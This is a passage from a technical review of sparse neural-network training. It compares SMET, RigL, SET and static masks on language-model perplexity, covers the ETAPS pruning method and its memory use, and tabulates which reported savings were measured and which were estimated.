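| Method | Density 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static mask | 22.90 | 23.55 | 25.40 | 27.44 |
| SET | 24.71 | 26.38 | 27.87 | 28.96 |
| RigL | 25.75 | 27.83 | 28.85 | 29.90 |
| SMET, random choice | 21.61 | 22.93 | 23.93 | 25.85 |
| SMET, choice by gradient | 22.52 | 24.01 | 24.78 | 26.50 |

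Without the repair, letting weights return was worse than never changing the mask, at every density. On ImageNet, by contrast, RigL beat a static mask by eight points at 95% sparsity. The optimizer may explain the difference. Evci and colleagues trained ResNet-50 using SGD with momentum, which doesn't divide by $\sqrt{v}$, so a returning weight's first steps are smaller than usual instead of larger.

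With the repair, SMET beat the static mask at every density. The version that chooses connections by gradient, as RigL does, did worse than the static mask at a density of 0.3 and worse than random choice at every density. So on this task the dense gradient didn't help even in choosing which weights to activate. Xiao and colleagues found the same order among static masks, SET, RigL and SMET when they trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights on another dataset. At a density of 0.125, SMET reached 21.80 there and the static mask 23.34.

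A further ablation on the LLaMA model shows how much each part of the repair contributes:

| Method | Density 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SET with warm-up only | 22.52 | 24.08 | 25.59 | 27.67 |
| SET with scaled learning rate only | 24.79 | 25.05 | 26.53 | 28.20 |
| Both (SMET) | 21.61 | 22.93 | 23.93 | 25.85 |

The warm-up removes most of the damage, but alone it still does worse than the static mask at densities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. SMET's lead there depends on the higher learning rate. The static-mask runs apparently used the ordinary rate, since the paper describes different learning rates only for methods that change the mask. A static mask might also improve with the higher rate, so part of SMET's advantage may not come from weights returning.

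The experiments also do not include the straight-through rule or zeroing after every step. They show that a language model can train well when masked weights have no gradients, stored values or moments, but they do not show that it would train worse with them.

At 4 bytes each, the separate step counts would raise the 2.0 GB in the accounting above to 2.4 GB. SMET can instead drop and activate weights in blocks that share one position and one step count. With blocks of 32, the positions and step counts together would take only 0.025 GB, but perplexity rose by about one point in a 1-billion-weight model at a density of 0.1.

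### Moving the trainable weights during pruning

*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, from October 2026, applies SMET's warm-up to pruning pretrained models. Its method, ETAPS, freezes the original weights and trains small corrections to some of them. For LLaMA-2-7B, it trains corrections to about 80 million weights, 1.2% of those it can prune. At each pruning stage, it moves some of these corrections to surviving weights with larger gradients.

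A newly chosen weight has no moments, even though it was active all along, so it has the same cold start. ETAPS gives it a separate step count and gradually raises its learning rate, as SMET does. ETAPS also starts $v$ at the square of the weight's average absolute gradient, which it already collects to decide what to prune, instead of at zero.

At 90% sparsity, ETAPS needed 26.40 GiB for the model, its optimizer state and other lasting data. Pruning with a simpler method and then fine-tuning every weight needed 103.73 GiB, and ELSA, which optimizes the weights and the mask together, needed 132.29 GiB. ETAPS also had the lowest perplexity, at 20.98, compared with 31.27 for full fine-tuning and 27.98 for ELSA.

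Almost half of ETAPS's memory goes to a dense buffer for the gradient averages, at 2 bytes per weight. The corrections and their moments take less than 2 GiB. The method still uses every gradient, and its backward pass remains dense, but it avoids storing moments for every weight, which would take much more memory. Pruned weights never return in ETAPS, so its results don't show whether gradient averages would be enough for re-entry without moments for every weight.

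### Which savings people have measured

Much of the literature counts arithmetic operations or bytes instead of timing a run or recording its memory use.

| Source | Saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Evci and colleagues | RigL trains ResNet-50 with 23% of the dense operations at 80% sparsity and 10% at 90% | Counted by formula |
| Jayakumar and colleagues | Keeping the dense weights in main memory frees memory on the accelerator | Proposed, not measured |
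| Xiao and colleagues | SMET at a density of 0.4 needs less memory for gradients and moments | Described as measured in the text, but as estimated in the figure's caption |
| Xiao and colleagues | A 1-billion-weight model with block sparsity runs about 1.3 times as fast at 70% sparsity and 1.6 times at 95% | Timed, for inference only |
| *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* | ETAPS needs a fifth of ELSA's memory and about half its GPU-hours | Measured, leaving out activations and temporary data |
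| *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* | Training takes 6% of the operations of dense SGD | Counted by formula |
| *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* | Training time falls by about half | Timed on a CPU |

The method in *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* updates only the active weights on most steps and lets the others return during occasional full updates, so it saves computation in much the same way as RigL. Its software was written to take advantage of zeros and ran on a processor that handles scattered zeros better than a GPU does, but it saved far less time than the operation count suggests.
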